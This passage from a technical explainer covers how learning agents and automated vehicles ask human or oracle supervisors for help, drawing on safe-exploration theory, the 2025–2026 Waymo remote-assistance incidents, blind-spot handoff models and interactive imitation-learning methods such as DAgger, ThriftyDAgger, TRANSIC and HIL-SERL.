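Here π<sup>m</sup> is the mentor's policy, *s*<sub>t</sub><sup>m</sup> are the states the mentor would reach, and *s*<sub>t</sub> and *a*<sub>t</sub> are the agent's states and actions. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the agent is in Hell, the regret keeps growing. The aim is for both the regret and the number of queries to grow more slowly than *T*, so the agent does almost as well as the mentor per step and asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

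The crucial assumption is *local generalization*: what the mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. For the state transitions, this means

$$\big\lVert P(s, \pi^m(s)) - P(s, \pi^m(s')) \big\rVert_{TV} \le \lambda \lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

The left side is the total variation between two distributions of the next state. The first results from taking the mentor's action for the current state *s*, and the second from taking, still in *s*, the mentor's action for another state *s*′. The right side is the distance between the two states times a constant λ. If λ is 1 and the states are 0.001 apart, using the action for *s*′ changes the probability of any outcome, including an irreversible one, by at most 0.001.

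One version of the algorithm, for a choice between two actions, works as follows.

1. The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates every policy the mentor might have, and gives them equal weight.
2. At each step, it proposes an action at random, with probabilities equal to the total weight of the candidates that recommend each action.
3. It looks for the nearest recorded state in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If that state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks, follows the mentor's answer and records it.
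4. Otherwise, it carries out the proposed action.
5. On a small random share of steps, it also uses the mentor's answer to update the weights. Candidates that disagree with the mentor lose about 63 percent of their weight before the agent rescales the total to 1.

Step 3 compares the current state only with states in which the mentor chose the action the agent is proposing. Suppose a delivery robot at a kerb proposes to cross. Even if it has seen the mentor wait at ten similar kerbs, crossing is still unfamiliar, so it asks the mentor.

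### How the queries and mistakes add up

Let *n* be the number of dimensions in the description of a state. With a suitable ε and share of random queries, Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of queries grow at most in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from factors that depend on λ, the complexity of the mentor's policy, the range of states visited and, for the regret, the logarithm of *T*.

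If we ignore constant and logarithmic factors, the agent in the proof makes about 32,000 random queries in a run of a million steps when the state is described by one number. From these queries it learns to predict the mentor well enough that it proposes a wrong action only about 32 times.

Here ε is 0.001. The agent acts on a wrong proposal only if the mentor took the same action in a state within that distance, so with λ = 1 each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the chance of ending up somewhere the mentor would not. The 32 mistakes together add at most about 3 percentage points. The unfamiliar states don't need too many queries, because each answer makes the area around it familiar for one action. An area may need another query if the agent proposes a wrong action there, but the agent makes few wrong proposals.

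Finally, the proof converts this risk into lost reward. The agent's states stay close to those the mentor would reach, except for that 3 percent chance that they diverge. Diverging can lose at most the full million points, so the expected regret is about 32,000 points, or 3 percent. For longer runs, the algorithm uses a smaller ε, and the total risk approaches zero.

The result is much weaker when states have more dimensions. By the same rough calculation, an agent would ask for help on 53 percent of a million steps if its states had ten dimensions, and on 93 percent if they had 100. With ten dimensions, reducing the rate to 1 percent would take 10<sup>44</sup> steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of queries, since the agent would no longer have to cover the whole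 space by asking. Recordings from a policy's earlier deployments might provide this data, though simulated recordings would include the simulator's errors.

The mentor's policy must also come from a known class of limited complexity. The limit can be a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of states for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each state. Rules of the form "brake if the distance is below some value" have a VC dimension of 1. This limit also requires that the environment cannot concentrate on a few borderline states. A finite Littlestone dimension is a stricter limit, but it removes that restriction on the environment.

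In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that without any such limit, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to end in catastrophe. Their example divides the states into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and λ is 1. The agent asks in 1,000 of them and guesses in the rest. A wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but over a million steps the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 80,000, while the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

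The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor, so an agent that learns from a reckless driver will drive almost as badly.

### When similar situations need different actions

Local generalization fails if a small change in the state makes the mentor's usual action dangerous. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the cancer risk rose abruptly above 3 millimetres, a 3.1-millimetre spot would be close in size to a 3-millimetre one but need different treatment. A better description of the spots would place the two far apart. The agent doesn't need to build that description explicitly, but its measure of distance has to separate them in the same way.

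Without local generalization, an agent can fail even when the mentor's policy is simple. In a second construction from Plaut and colleagues (2024), the mentor takes one action in a single narrow section and the other action everywhere else, and any mistake is fatal. If there are 10,000 sections and the agent spreads 1,000 queries over different ones, it has a 90 percent chance of never asking in that one section, which it will pass through about 100 times in a million steps.

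Perceptual aliasing is worse still, because the two states have identical descriptions, so the distance between them is zero. The theorem excludes it by assuming that the agent observes the full state. If a car used the algorithm anyway, it would ask about the first large white vehicle, learn to drive on, and treat every later one as familiar, including the ambulance. The random queries wouldn't prevent this, because on familiar steps the algorithm uses the mentor's answer only for learning and still takes its own proposed action. A siren detector would help if it moved the ambulance more than ε away from every recorded van, since the car would then ask when it first detected a siren.

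## Handing control to an oracle that is slow, busy or wrong

The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' model answers at once, and its choices define good performance. But a person in a remote operations centre may be busy with another vehicle or misread a video image. Designers therefore have to choose what the machine asks for, what the person sees, and what the machine does while it waits for an answer.

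### From a yes or no to a full takeover

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate automated vehicles how people assist them remotely. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives its remote specialists the least control. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that they can only give information or advice, which the truck acts on only if it can find a safe way to do so. Tesla's reply describes the most control. As a last resort, its operators can drive a robotaxi directly, but they can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less, and the system limits them to 10 miles per hour.

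The table lists examples from the replies, starting with the smallest requests.

| Kind of help | Example | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | A Waymo robotaxi needs to know whether its cabin is clean | Look and answer |
| An approval | A May Mobility vehicle proposes a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved behaviour | Judge one proposed action |
| A route | A Zoox robotaxi needs a path to follow | Understand the scene and plan |
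| One movement | A Tesla operator nudges a car a short way forwards or backwards | Check the surroundings and give one command |
| A takeover | A Tesla operator drives the car at low speed | Control the car continuously |

A small request takes little time and works over a slow connection, but it helps only if the machine asks the right question. A takeover lets a person deal with problems that no prepared question covers, but delay then matters much more. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the company's US centres and 250 for those abroad. At 250 milliseconds each way, even an instant response arrives half a second after the event, by which time a car has travelled 2.2 metres at 10 miles per hour or 14.5 metres at 65. Senator Markey's office found that delays varied between companies, and inferred that each company decides for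 itself how much delay is unsafe.

The person also needs better information than the machine has. According to Zoox's reply, its remote staff see and hear the same things as the car's system, and also see its planned next move. If they received only a diagram of the objects the car had recognised, an ambulance classed as a van would look like a van to them too. They need the camera image or the sound of the siren to resolve this perceptual aliasing.

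### While the machine waits

A query is safe only if the machine has something safe to do until the answer arrives. Suppose a car travelling at 30 miles per hour detects a confusing junction 80 metres ahead. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 30 metres to stop. It can drive on for 50 metres, or 3.7 seconds, before it must brake. If the answer usually takes ten seconds, the car should ask earlier or slow down as it asks. Otherwise, it will usually have to stop.

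Aurora's trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no specialist responds. Waymo says in its reply that its cars keep making their own decisions while they wait, and resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Stopping is often the simplest fallback, but a stopped car can block a junction, and a walking robot may fall over if it freezes mid-step.

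In an advice-based system, the machine keeps control throughout, so the oracle has nothing to hand back. A Waymo agent, for example, typically spends only seconds on a request and is then available to other cars. If the oracle does take over, the system needs a rule for returning control to the machine. If the same risk threshold is used for both handovers, control may switch back and forth whenever the risk hovers around it. Designers can prevent this with two thresholds, for example by giving the oracle control when the risk exceeds 5 percent and returning it only when the risk falls below 1 percent.

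### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed.

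Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' claims that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Such a safeguard can work when the car has independent evidence. For example, Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested route because it had detected an approaching cyclist. The safeguard is weaker when the person is wrong about the same fact the car was unsure of.

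The car can still treat the answer as evidence instead of an order. Suppose it starts out 90 percent sure that the bus is loading, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time, whichever answer is right. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{loading} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16.$$

A 16 percent chance of driving past children boarding a bus is far too high, so the car should stay stopped and ask a second person. These probabilities are invented, and the NTSB has neither explained how the real car weighed the agent's answer nor determined the probable cause. The calculation also assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the car's, but glare that hides the lights from the camera may mislead both the car and the agent.

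### Choosing between two imperfect drivers

Mistakes like the one in Austin can be isolated, but an oracle can also have blind spots. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that learned to drive in a simulator with trucks but no ambulances. Its human helper recognises ambulances but is used to roads without large vehicles. The paper's method predicts the blind spots of both and gives control to whichever is less likely to err. It learns from simulator data and a limited number of human demonstrations, without anyone judging the agent's choices or supplying real-world rewards.

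The method assumes that the agent's sensors detect the important differences but that the agent learned in training to ignore them. For example, the car may have an ambulance detector that its driving policy never uses because the simulator contained no ambulances. This problem is easier than true perceptual aliasing. Even a partial signal gives some protection, because if a noisy detector picks up 30 percent of ambulances, the model can learn to hand over control in those cases.

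First, the method finds the features that the person uses and the agent ignores. It trains a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to predict the person's actions from everything the agent can sense, and keeps the features with nonzero weight. It then removes, one at a time, features that add nothing to what the agent already uses, and stops when any further removal would make the predictions less accurate. For instance, if the agent measures the distance to the next car with a proximity sensor, a camera-based car detector may be redundant.

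The second step produces labels for two blind-spot models, one for the agent and one for the person.

| Data | What the method finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The person's predicted action would earn much less than the agent's | Human blind spot |
| Demonstrations | The two would act differently, and a feature that the agent ignores is present | Agent blind spot |
| Demonstrations | The two would act differently, and no such feature is present | Human error, which counts as a human blind spot |

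The researchers treat the agent as safe throughout the simulation data because they assume it learned the best policy there. In the demonstrations, either the agent or the person could be wrong, so the method uses the ignored features to decide which one made the mistake. For example, it attributes a disagreement near an ambulance to the agent and one on an empty road to the person.

### Estimating how common each blind spot is

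Simulation data are far more plentiful than demonstrations. Suppose the researchers pooled 99,000 simulated situations, of which 20 percent were human blind spots, with 1,000 demonstrated situations, of which 10 percent were agent blind spots. Human blind spots would make up 19.8 percent of the pooled data and agent blind spots only 0.1 percent. A model trained on the pooled data would greatly underestimate how often the agent needs help.

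To correct this, the method estimates the real-world shares of human blind spots, α<sub>h</sub>, agent blind spots, α<sub>a</sub>, and situations that both can handle, α<sub>n</sub>. It assumes that the simulation contains only human blind spots and situations that both can handle, and that the demonstrations contain only agent blind spots and situations that both can handle. With shares of 20 and 10 percent, this gives

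$$\frac{\alpha_h}{\alpha_h + \alpha_n} = 0.2, \qquad \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_a + \alpha_n} = 0.1, \qquad \alpha_h + \alpha_a + \alpha_n = 1.$$

The first equation makes α<sub>h</sub> a quarter of α<sub>n</sub>, and the second makes α<sub>a</sub> a ninth of it. Therefore

$$\alpha_n\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9}\right) = 1,$$

so both can cope in about 73 percent of real situations, the person has a blind spot in 18 percent, and the agent has one in 8 percent. The last two figures are lower than the original 20 and 10 percent because the real world also contains the situations that each data set leaves out.

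The estimate is accurate only if the data sets contain situations in the same proportions as the agent encounters them. If someone recorded the demonstrations near a hospital, where 30 percent of situations involved an agent blind spot, the estimated share would rise from 8 to 26 percent, and the agent would hand over control too often elsewhere.

The method resamples the labelled data to match these shares and trains two random forests. One estimates the probability *p*<sub>a</sub> that the current situation is a blind spot for the agent, and the other estimates the same probability for the person, *p*<sub>h</sub>. The agent acts if *p*<sub>a</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>h</sub>, and otherwise the person does. This rule ignores the penalty for asking, so it calls the person even when their risk is only a tenth of a percentage point lower. If a failure loses 500 points, calling the person in that case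 saves half a point on average, which is less than the penalty for a 5-point query.

### Ambulances, trucks and red trees

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on a version of Catcher and on a simulated three-lane motorway. In Catcher, the "human" was another program trained by reinforcement learning. The agent had practised with red and blue fruits of one size and learned to ignore size. The human had seen only blue fruits, both small and large. Large blue fruits were therefore blind spots for the agent, and small red ones were blind spots for the human. On the motorway, the agent had trouble near ambulances and the human had trouble near trucks.

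In both tests, the learned handoff rule earned far more reward than either the agent or the human alone. It nearly matched a comparison rule that learned from real-world rewards when to use each of them, and it let the agent act more often, which would reduce the demands on a real person. On the motorway, rewards fell for every method as ambulance encounters became more common, because sometimes neither the agent nor the human had a safe move.

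The first step, choosing relevant features, was essential. The simulated motorway had green trees, while the trees in the demonstrations and the test world were red. Without feature selection, the model associated red trees with agent blind spots. Since every test situation contained red trees, it always gave the human control and earned no more reward than the human alone.

The researchers then made the human choose wrong actions at random. Rewards fell, but the learned rule held up better than the alternatives because it gave control to the agent in situations both could handle. It even beat the comparison rule, which had learned to rely on a human who made no random errors.

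The method doesn't cover situations in which both the agent and the person are blind, because none of its three shares includes them. A large red fruit or an ambulance beside a truck could be such a situation. If *p*<sub>a</sub> is 0.9 and *p*<sub>h</sub> is 0.8, the rule hands control to a person who will probably fail. Designers could add a third option, such as slowing down or pulling over, for cases in which both probabilities are high. But the two models may not give high probabilities in these situations, since neither data set is supposed to contain them.

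### Watching all the time or answering on request

An oracle can watch continuously or respond only when the machine requests help. A person who watches continuously can catch mistakes that the machine doesn't detect, but people struggle to stay alert when nothing happens for hours. Continuous watching also limits how many machines each person can supervise.

Waymo's agents respond only to requests from its cars and do not monitor them. This spares the agents long periods of uneventful watching, but it provides no protection when a car's software is wrong but confident, because the car then sends no request. Zoox's staff do monitor its fleet, but they give guidance only when a car requests it.

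People who answer requests can be tired or distracted. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, and the company restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation at their desks. Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift on active work, and its software checks for inattention. Waymo removes agents from live work after a mistake until they have retrained. The companies themselves reported these precautions and gave no evidence of how well they work.

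The replies from Aurora, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox include no error rates for remote staff. Waymo gives the average time from a request to an answer only as "a matter of seconds". Designers need the error rate and the average response time to decide when a query is worthwhile. They also need the slowest response times, because a machine has to stay safe during the longest wait.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

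On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

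In a timeline for California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals failed from about noon and that its cars had no notable problems at first. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help began to far exceed the usual number, and answers took longer. The cars were designed to stay put in this situation until an agent responded, so some waited at junctions where the signals were out and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

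Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that its cars may not always have needed help.

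KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county's transport authority (SFCTA), both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The regulatory filing suggests that they counted each stop as a separate car, since only 829 cars were in the area. The retrieval counts are close, with 62 according to Waymo and at least 63 according to the transport authority.

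According to the transport authority, waiting Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that a 911 dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. A state law gave companies until July 2026 to provide a line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds.

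Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline partly supports him, since the cars could handle dark signals and usually drove on eventually. But the rule that made them ask for confirmation and wait was also a design decision, which Waymo made as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

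### Why average demand is a poor guide to staffing

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. That can be plenty if the vehicles request help at different times. But cars in one city share the same streets and power supply and run the same software, so one event can make many of them request help at once.

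Suppose 600 robotaxis each ask for help once an hour and an agent needs 30 seconds per answer. On average, the fleet then sends 10 requests a minute and keeps five agents busy. Ten agents can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars ask independently, more than 20 requests arrive in fewer than 0.2 percent of minutes.

During a blackout, each car that is still driving asks once every 10 minutes. At first the fleet sends 60 requests a minute, three times what the agents can answer, so the queue grows. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when 200 cars are driving and 400 are waiting. The 200 send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer, and each car that asks waits about 20 minutes. Six hours at 60 requests a minute would raise the yearly average only from 10 to 10.03, so planners who look at that average would hardly notice the blackout.

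The variance of the number of requests shows the same problem. If each of *n* cars asks in a given minute with probability *q*, and ρ is the correlation between any two cars' requests, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(N) = n\,q(1-q)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big].$$

With 600 cars and *q* = 1/60, the average is 10 requests whether or not the cars ask independently. The standard deviation is about 3 if they do, and about 17 if ρ is only 0.05. Ten spare agents can therefore handle a surge of more than three standard deviations in the first case, but only about half a standard deviation in the second.

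Sharing agents between cities helps with local surges. Five such cities with a common pool of 50 agents could answer 100 requests a minute, just enough for 60 from the blacked-out city and 10 from each of the others. A faulty software update that confused the cars in all five cities would produce 300 requests a minute, three times what the pool could answer.

Adding agents can't solve every problem caused by a surge. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted in an analysis that some robotaxis in San Francisco blocked others. Clearing such a jam can require moving particular cars first, since the third car in a line can't proceed while the first is still waiting. This is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

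Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. In the example, if each car asked every 40 minutes instead of every 10, the total would fall to 15 requests a minute, which ten agents could answer. The cars would have to be safe enough at dark junctions without the extra confirmations.

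The penalty for a query should also rise as the queue grows. In the earlier example, where a failure loses 500 points and a query loses 5, the car asks under the cost rule when its risk exceeds 2 percent. If every minute of blocking the road loses another point, a 20-minute wait raises that threshold to 6 percent. The threshold should be higher still for the fleet as a whole, because each extra request delays every later one by 3 seconds until the backlog clears.

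## Using the oracle's answers to improve the policy

An oracle's answer tells the agent what to do in one situation, but designers can also use it to retrain the policy so that the agent needs less help later. This works if the agent's observations include the information that the answer depends on. If they don't, retraining only replaces one mistake with another, and the answer is more useful for marking a situation where the agent should keep asking for help.

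### What retraining can and can't fix

Suppose the car from the running example drives near a hospital, where 10 of every 1,000 large white vehicles are ambulances. It asks an infallible oracle about 1,000 of them and records 990 "drive on" answers and 10 "pull over" answers, all for the same observation. As before, the car loses 1 point for an unnecessary stop and 500 for blocking an ambulance.

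A policy that copies the most common answer will always drive on and block all 10 ambulances. A policy that maximizes reward will always pull over and make 990 unnecessary stops. A policy that copies each answer as often as the oracle gives it will pull over at random for 1 percent of vehicles, which still blocks nearly every ambulance. More answers of the same kind won't improve any of these policies.

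Now suppose engineers add a siren detector that responds to 9 of the 10 ambulances and, wrongly, to 10 of the 990 vans. The table shows the results for the next 1,000 vehicles.

| What the car does | Ambulances blocked | Unnecessary stops | Points lost at 0.1 per query | Points lost at 1 per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drives on | 10 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Always pulls over | 0 | 990 | 990 | 990 |
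| Asks about every vehicle | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pulls over when it detects a siren | 1 | 10 | 510 | 510 |

If queries lose few points, the car should keep asking the oracle even with the detector, because the one missed ambulance loses more points than 1,000 queries. If each query loses 1 point, the retrained policy does better.

Sometimes the agent's sensors already detect the difference but the policy doesn't use it, so retraining needs no new hardware. Designers can check for this by training a classifier on some of the oracle's answers, using all the agent's sensor data and recent history, and testing it on the rest. If the classifier identifies the "pull over" cases much better than chance, retraining is worth trying. If it doesn't, the sensors may be missing the difference, or 10 ambulances may be too few examples to learn from.

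### Asking about the states the policy reaches

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the standard way to learn from an expert's answers. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to prevent the compounding errors that occur when a policy trained only on demonstrations strays from the states the expert visited.

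Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step costs at most 1, and the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits. The policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the excess can reach 100, which is the highest total cost possible.

DAgger works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy it.
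2. The policy runs, and the software records the states it reaches.
3. The expert says what it would have done in each of those states.
4. The next policy trains on these answers together with all the earlier data.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the designers keep the policy that does best in validation.

Let ε now be the policy's error rate in the states that it reaches itself. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With *J* as the expected total cost and π\* as the expert's policy, Ross and colleagues prove that

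$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon.$$

If a mistake adds at most 5 to the cost, the possible excess in the example falls from 100 to 5. With enough rounds and data, DAgger finds a policy that comes close to this kind of bound, where ε depends on how well the best available policy can match the expert's answers. Near the hospital, even that policy disagrees with 1 percent of the expert's answers about white vehicles, however many rounds the designers run. The bound also loses its advantage when mistakes are irreversible, because *u* can then be as large as *T*.

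Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a person as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program. On a physical robot, step 2 lets a poor policy run unattended. Step 3 is also awkward for people, who find it hard to name the right action without holding the controls.

### Letting the person or the robot start an intervention

HG-DAgger lets a person decide when to take over from the policy, and trains the policy on these takeovers. According to Wan and colleagues, the method also uses the takeovers to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, so that the trained policy can flag similar states. But someone has to watch the policy throughout training.

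Other variants let the robot request the takeover. In SafeDAgger, the robot does so when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the supervisor's. LazyDAgger adds a stricter condition for returning control, which makes interventions longer but less frequent. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that a difference in actions is a poor measure of risk. A large difference may be harmless while a gripper moves through empty space, and a small one can ruin a grasp.

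ThriftyDAgger instead requests help when a state is unfamiliar, meaning that several copies of the policy disagree, or risky. It defines risk as

$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a),$$

where *Q̂* estimates the chance that the current policy will reach the goal after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later success counting for less. The supervisor sets a budget, such as requests on 1 percent of steps. The algorithm then sets each threshold at the score that 1 percent of the policy's visited states exceed. After every episode, it retrains the policy on the person's actions and updates the risk estimate for the new policy.

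Hoque and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. All the methods started with 30 demonstrations and then trained for 10,000 steps.

| Method | Interventions per training episode | Human actions per training episode | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
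| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The training figures count only successful episodes. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person least often but needed about twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger, so some of its higher success rate may come from more human data.

In an experiment where a physical surgical robot routed a cable around four pegs, training used 25 demonstrations and 1,500 steps. Without help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, HG-DAgger's in 10, and a policy trained only on demonstrations in none. With help, both interactive methods succeeded in all 15.

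Reducing interruptions matters most when one person supervises several robots. In a comparison of ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, ten participants each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the participants found 33 matching pairs, compared with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs with LazyDAgger.

### Adding a correction to a simulator-trained policy

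Retraining a whole policy on a few dozen corrections can destroy useful behaviour it learned in simulation. *TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by leaving the simulator-trained policy unchanged and training a separate *residual policy* to adjust its actions. This residual policy runs on the robot, unlike the residual models that engineers add to a simulator, which are used during training.

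1. Reinforcement learning trains a policy in simulation with access to exact information about the objects. A second policy, the *base policy*, learns to copy its successful attempts from three-dimensional point clouds like those that real depth cameras provide.
2. The base policy runs on a real arm, and a person takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or makes a mistake.
3. The software records the joint positions before and after each correction, and the residual policy learns to predict the difference.
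4. A *gate* learns from the same recordings when a person would intervene.

For the joints, the resulting command is

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + g\,a_{\text{residual}},$$

where the gate *g* is 1 if it predicts that a correction is necessary and 0 otherwise. If the base policy lowers the gripper too far, for example, the residual policy can raise it again.

The researchers tested four steps of assembling a small table, with 20 real trials per method and task.

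| Task | Attempts recorded with corrections | Corrections | Randomized simulation only | HG-DAgger | TRANSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the tabletop into a corner | 20 | 62 | 35% | 65% | 100% |
| Reach and grasp a leg | 100 | 434 | 60% | 30% | 95% |
| Insert the leg | 90 | 489 | 15% | 35% | 45% |
| Screw in the leg | 17 | 58 | 35% | 40% | 85% |

Policies transferred without randomization or real data succeeded in 10, 35, 0 and 0 percent of trials on the four tasks. On the grasping task, HG-DAgger did worse than randomized simulation alone, even though it learned from real corrections. Jiang and colleagues attribute such results to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites old skills. IWR, which also retrains the whole policy, fell from 65 percent success at grasping with half the corrections to 40 percent with all of them, while TRANSIC rose from 80 to 95 percent.

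The researchers also exaggerated five mismatches, for instance by shortening the gripper's fingers by 9 centimetres or sticking high-friction tape to the tabletop. TRANSIC averaged 77 percent success across these tests, compared with 18 percent for IWR. This is good evidence that corrections can repair undiagnosed mismatches, provided the robot can observe what it needs to correct.

The residual policy receives the same observations as the base policy, along with the base policy's proposed action, so it can't distinguish situations that look identical to the base policy. The robot also failed the insertion task in more than half the trials, even though that task took the most corrections. In that task, the robot would have to keep asking for help. The gate that decides when to apply the residual might be able to trigger these requests, because replacing it with a person raised average success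 only from 81 to 82 percent. Jiang and colleagues did not test this use, and their operators decided when to intervene.

### Reinforcement learning with a person at the controls

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which uses a person's corrections to guide reinforcement learning on the physical robot. The policy can therefore improve on the person correcting it, unlike a policy that only copies corrections. HIL-SERL starts with a general-purpose vision network but no simulator-trained policy. This avoids the reality gap, but every task requires training time on the robot.

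An operator first records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practises by itself while the operator watches and takes over when it gets stuck or is likely to fail.

The system keeps two stores of data. Demonstrations go into one, the robot's own experience goes into the other, and interventions go into both. Each update draws half its examples from each store and trains a value function to satisfy

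$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action that the current policy would choose there. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher values. Since rewards count for less the later they arrive, it also learns to finish sooner.

HIL-SERL trained robots to insert computer memory, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt with two arms, among other tasks. Its policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each individual task, after 1 to 2.5 hours of robot training for most tasks and 6 hours for the timing belt. Imitation policies succeeded 49.7 percent of the time on average. For most tasks, these were trained with HG-DAgger, using the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

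The corrections were essential for some tasks. Given 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same learning method succeeded in 48 percent of trials at inserting computer memory and never succeeded at assembling a car dashboard. Luo and colleagues plotted the share of time under human control for some tasks, and in those it fell to zero during training.

They did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings or randomize the conditions extensively, so near-perfect success at one workbench is weak evidence of success at another with different lighting or parts. They also warn operators against repeatedly finishing the task for the robot in long interventions, because this makes the value function overestimate returns and destabilizes training. The overestimates probably arise because the robot's earlier actions get credit for a success that the person produced.

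Several newer systems build on this approach. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two of them: ConRFT, which combines imitation with value learning to fine-tune vision-language-action models, and HAPO, which uses interventions to steer such models away from poor movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* criticises this line of work for learning each task as one undivided process and for not explicitly addressing changes in appearance. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the value function around the actions people choose, to learn more from each correction. Its tests cover five tasks on a real robot arm, each starting from 20 demonstrations.

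### Recoveries that the policy never sees

Corrections tend to stop just before a failure, much as the blind-spot models in Catcher had no labels close to the bad fruit. A robot trained on these corrections may learn to avoid dropping a part without learning how to pick one up from the floor.

HIL-SERL reduces this problem by letting the robot explore between interventions. When people forced the gripper open during a task, the robot grasped the object again and continued. Luo and colleagues credit exploration for this recovery, which they consider hard to achieve by imitation. RaC, another method that *Semantics-to-Contact* describes, trains directly on human corrections that show how to recover during long tasks.

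Exploration is acceptable when the worst outcome is minor, such as a dropped memory card. For more serious failures, engineers can set up the resulting state without letting the failure happen, for example by laying a part on the floor and demonstrating how to retrieve it. They can also start simulated episodes in such states.

### When the interventions stop

Interventions can become less frequent because the policy has improved, but also because the supervisor has become less attentive or no dangerous situation has come up. If one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, a car that never pulls over for ambulances has a 61 percent chance of passing 500 large white vehicles without needing a correction. Even HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent.

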